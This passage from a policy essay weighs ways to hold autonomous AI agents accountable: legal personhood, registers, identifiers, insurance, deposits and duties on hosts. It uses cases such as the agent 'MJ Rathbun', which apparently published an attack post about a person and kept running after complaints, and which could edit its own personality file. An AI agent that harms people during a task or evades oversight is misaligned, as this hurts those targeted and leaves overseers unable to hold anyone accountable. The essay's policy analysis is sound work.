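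An address would also let people treat an agent as the same one after its personality changes. When asked whether the deployer could have told MJ Rathbun to behave better, Shambaugh doubted that an agent with a new personality would be the same agent. MJ Rathbun could edit its own personality file, so by that standard it might have become a new agent in the middle of a lawsuit. A company stays liable for its debts when it replaces its directors, and an agent's debts could likewise stay attached to its address.

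**Duties may bring claims to rights.** A person who can lose money in court must first be able to own it, and usually has a right to be heard before losing it. Leibo and colleagues would reply that unbundling lets a society grant only those rights, but the society may later grant more. American companies began with a fairly narrow legal status, and courts later gave them rights to political speech. The paper's discussion of the river goes further than its discussion of the ship, imagining a community that might one day feel a duty to care for an AI that had taught its children for generations.

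The law could get most of what the ship example offers without calling the agent a person. In US forfeiture cases, the named defendant can be a sum of cash, and nobody thinks the cash is a person. A legislature could allow claims against an agent's account in the same way. Leibo and colleagues might answer that this is personhood in their thin sense, in which case the disagreement is mostly about a word. But they recommend asking whether a distinction makes a practical difference, and this word probably does. Part of their paper discusses the harm of treating companion AIs as persons, and a law that called software a person would make that mistake easier.

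The example is also less common than it sounds. When someone dies, their property, usually including a server account and the money in it, normally passes to heirs, or to the state if there are none. The agent would then have an owner who didn't know about it. This may be just as bad for the victim, but the law would need a way to find and notify that owner more than it would need a new kind of legal person.

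### Registers, identifiers, deposits and hosts

Other proposals try to ensure in advance that a person or some money can be found if something goes wrong. They work better in some of these cases than in others.

| Measure | MJ Rathbun | The Medicare breach | An ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status for the agent | It had no known money to take | Would give OpenAI something else to blame | Gives the victim a defendant |
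| Register of agents | Works only if GitHub turns away unregistered agents | Unlikely to cover internal tests | Works if entries expire |
| Identifier tied to a person | Leads to the deployer | No help until someone notices the breach | May lead to a dead person |
| Compulsory insurance | Pays only if Shambaugh has a legal claim | OpenAI can pay for itself | Lapses when the premiums stop |
| Deposit | Pays only if Shambaugh has a legal claim | OpenAI can pay for itself | Outlasts the owner |
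| Duties on hosts and payment companies | GitHub can remove the post and suspend the account | Little help, because OpenAI ran the agent itself | Can stop the agent and freeze its money |

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that central registration suits agents badly, because people can copy and delete them within moments, on platforms that don't trust one another. This is a problem for a register that lists every copy, but it would matter much less for one that lists deployers and gives each a single number covering all their agents. Deployers who wanted to stay hidden still wouldn't sign up voluntarily, so a register depends on large websites checking it. Requiring yearly renewal would deal with most ownerless agents, because a registration would lapse after its owner died.

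**Identifiers tied to a responsible person.** Unlike a register, which someone has to consult, an identifier travels with the agent's actions. Chan and colleagues, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), propose using identifiers to tie those actions to a person or company. Ramil and colleagues go further, proposing an identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the AI model, a record of how the agent normally behaves, a cryptographic key, and a permission with an end date that links the agent to a responsible human. The behaviour record is meant to catch someone who registers a harmless model and then secretly swaps in a malicious one.

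The MJ Rathbun case shows a problem with the first two parts. The agent's deployer kept switching models, as many honest deployers do to save money, so the fingerprint would have changed each time. Someone who rents a model over the internet also generally can't examine its internal numbers to compute a fingerprint. The link to a human is much more useful, and it doesn't depend on the other parts. If the permission has an end date, it also covers the case of the dead owner, because websites can refuse the agent after that date.

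GitHub could check who a deployer was, show only a number beside the agent's posts, and release the name only if a court ordered it. This would protect the deployer of an agent that published fair criticism of a powerful company, whose lawyers would like to know who sent it. Shambaugh thinks people should be free to write angry posts about perceived injustice. But under this rule he might not have got the name, if a court agreed with him that the post wasn't libellous. It would make sense to add a milder remedy, in which GitHub forwards a complaint to the deployer and suspends the agent if no person replies within a day or so. Forwarding the complaint wouldn't be enough by itself, because MJ Rathbun's deployer had already heard of negative feedback and left the agent running.

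Insurance and deposits both provide money when a deployer has none, but insurance requires far less from each deployer to cover the same loss. Suppose that 10,000 people run agents, and each year one of those agents causes a £20,000 loss (invented figures). Insurance would cost each person £2 a year plus a share of the insurer's expenses. If each person instead had to deposit the full £20,000, they would tie up £200 million between them. A £200 deposit would be affordable but would cover only 1% of the loss.

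Deposits work faster than insurance. Ramil and colleagues want deployers to pledge money in advance because a trading agent can empty a shared fund with one malicious act, long before any panel could settle a dispute. For ordinary agents, insurance with a small deposit seems better, and the deposit could pay a first claim if the policy had lapsed. But Shambaugh said in an interview that this risk is hard to price without a law that sets out who is responsible. Compulsory insurance needs an identifier too, because a victim can't claim on a policy without knowing whose it is.

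**Hosts and payment companies.** MJ Rathbun's deployer could hide the agent's activity from each AI company by switching between them, but not from GitHub, where the agent submitted its code and which hosted the blog that carried the attack. Websites like GitHub could be required to keep verified contact details, save records after a complaint, and suspend an agent that nobody takes responsibility for.

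The hosting company is best placed to act against an ownerless agent, because the agent has to pay it for servers. If hosts and payment companies had to confirm every year that a living person or an existing company stood behind each account, most ownerless agents would stop within a year of the owner's death, before a court had to decide whether the agents were legal persons. The host could hold any remaining money for the heirs or for people with claims.

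These duties would also give a lot of power to companies that would rather avoid trouble. A host that faces a fine for ignoring a complaint, and nothing for acting on a false one, will suspend almost anyone who is complained about. A phone network could then shut down a bill-saving agent by complaining about it. Deployers would need a quick way to appeal, and hosts should face some penalty for careless suspensions as well as for carelessly failing to act.

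None of these measures works on an agent that runs a free model on someone's own computer, uses a false name and keeps no money in a bank. Shambaugh notes that the software behind MJ Rathbun is open source and can run on open models, so no company can switch off every copy. Such an agent still needs other people's websites to do much harm to a stranger. A site could let unidentified agents read its pages but require a verified contact before they post about a named person, which would have been a modest requirement for MJ Rathbun.
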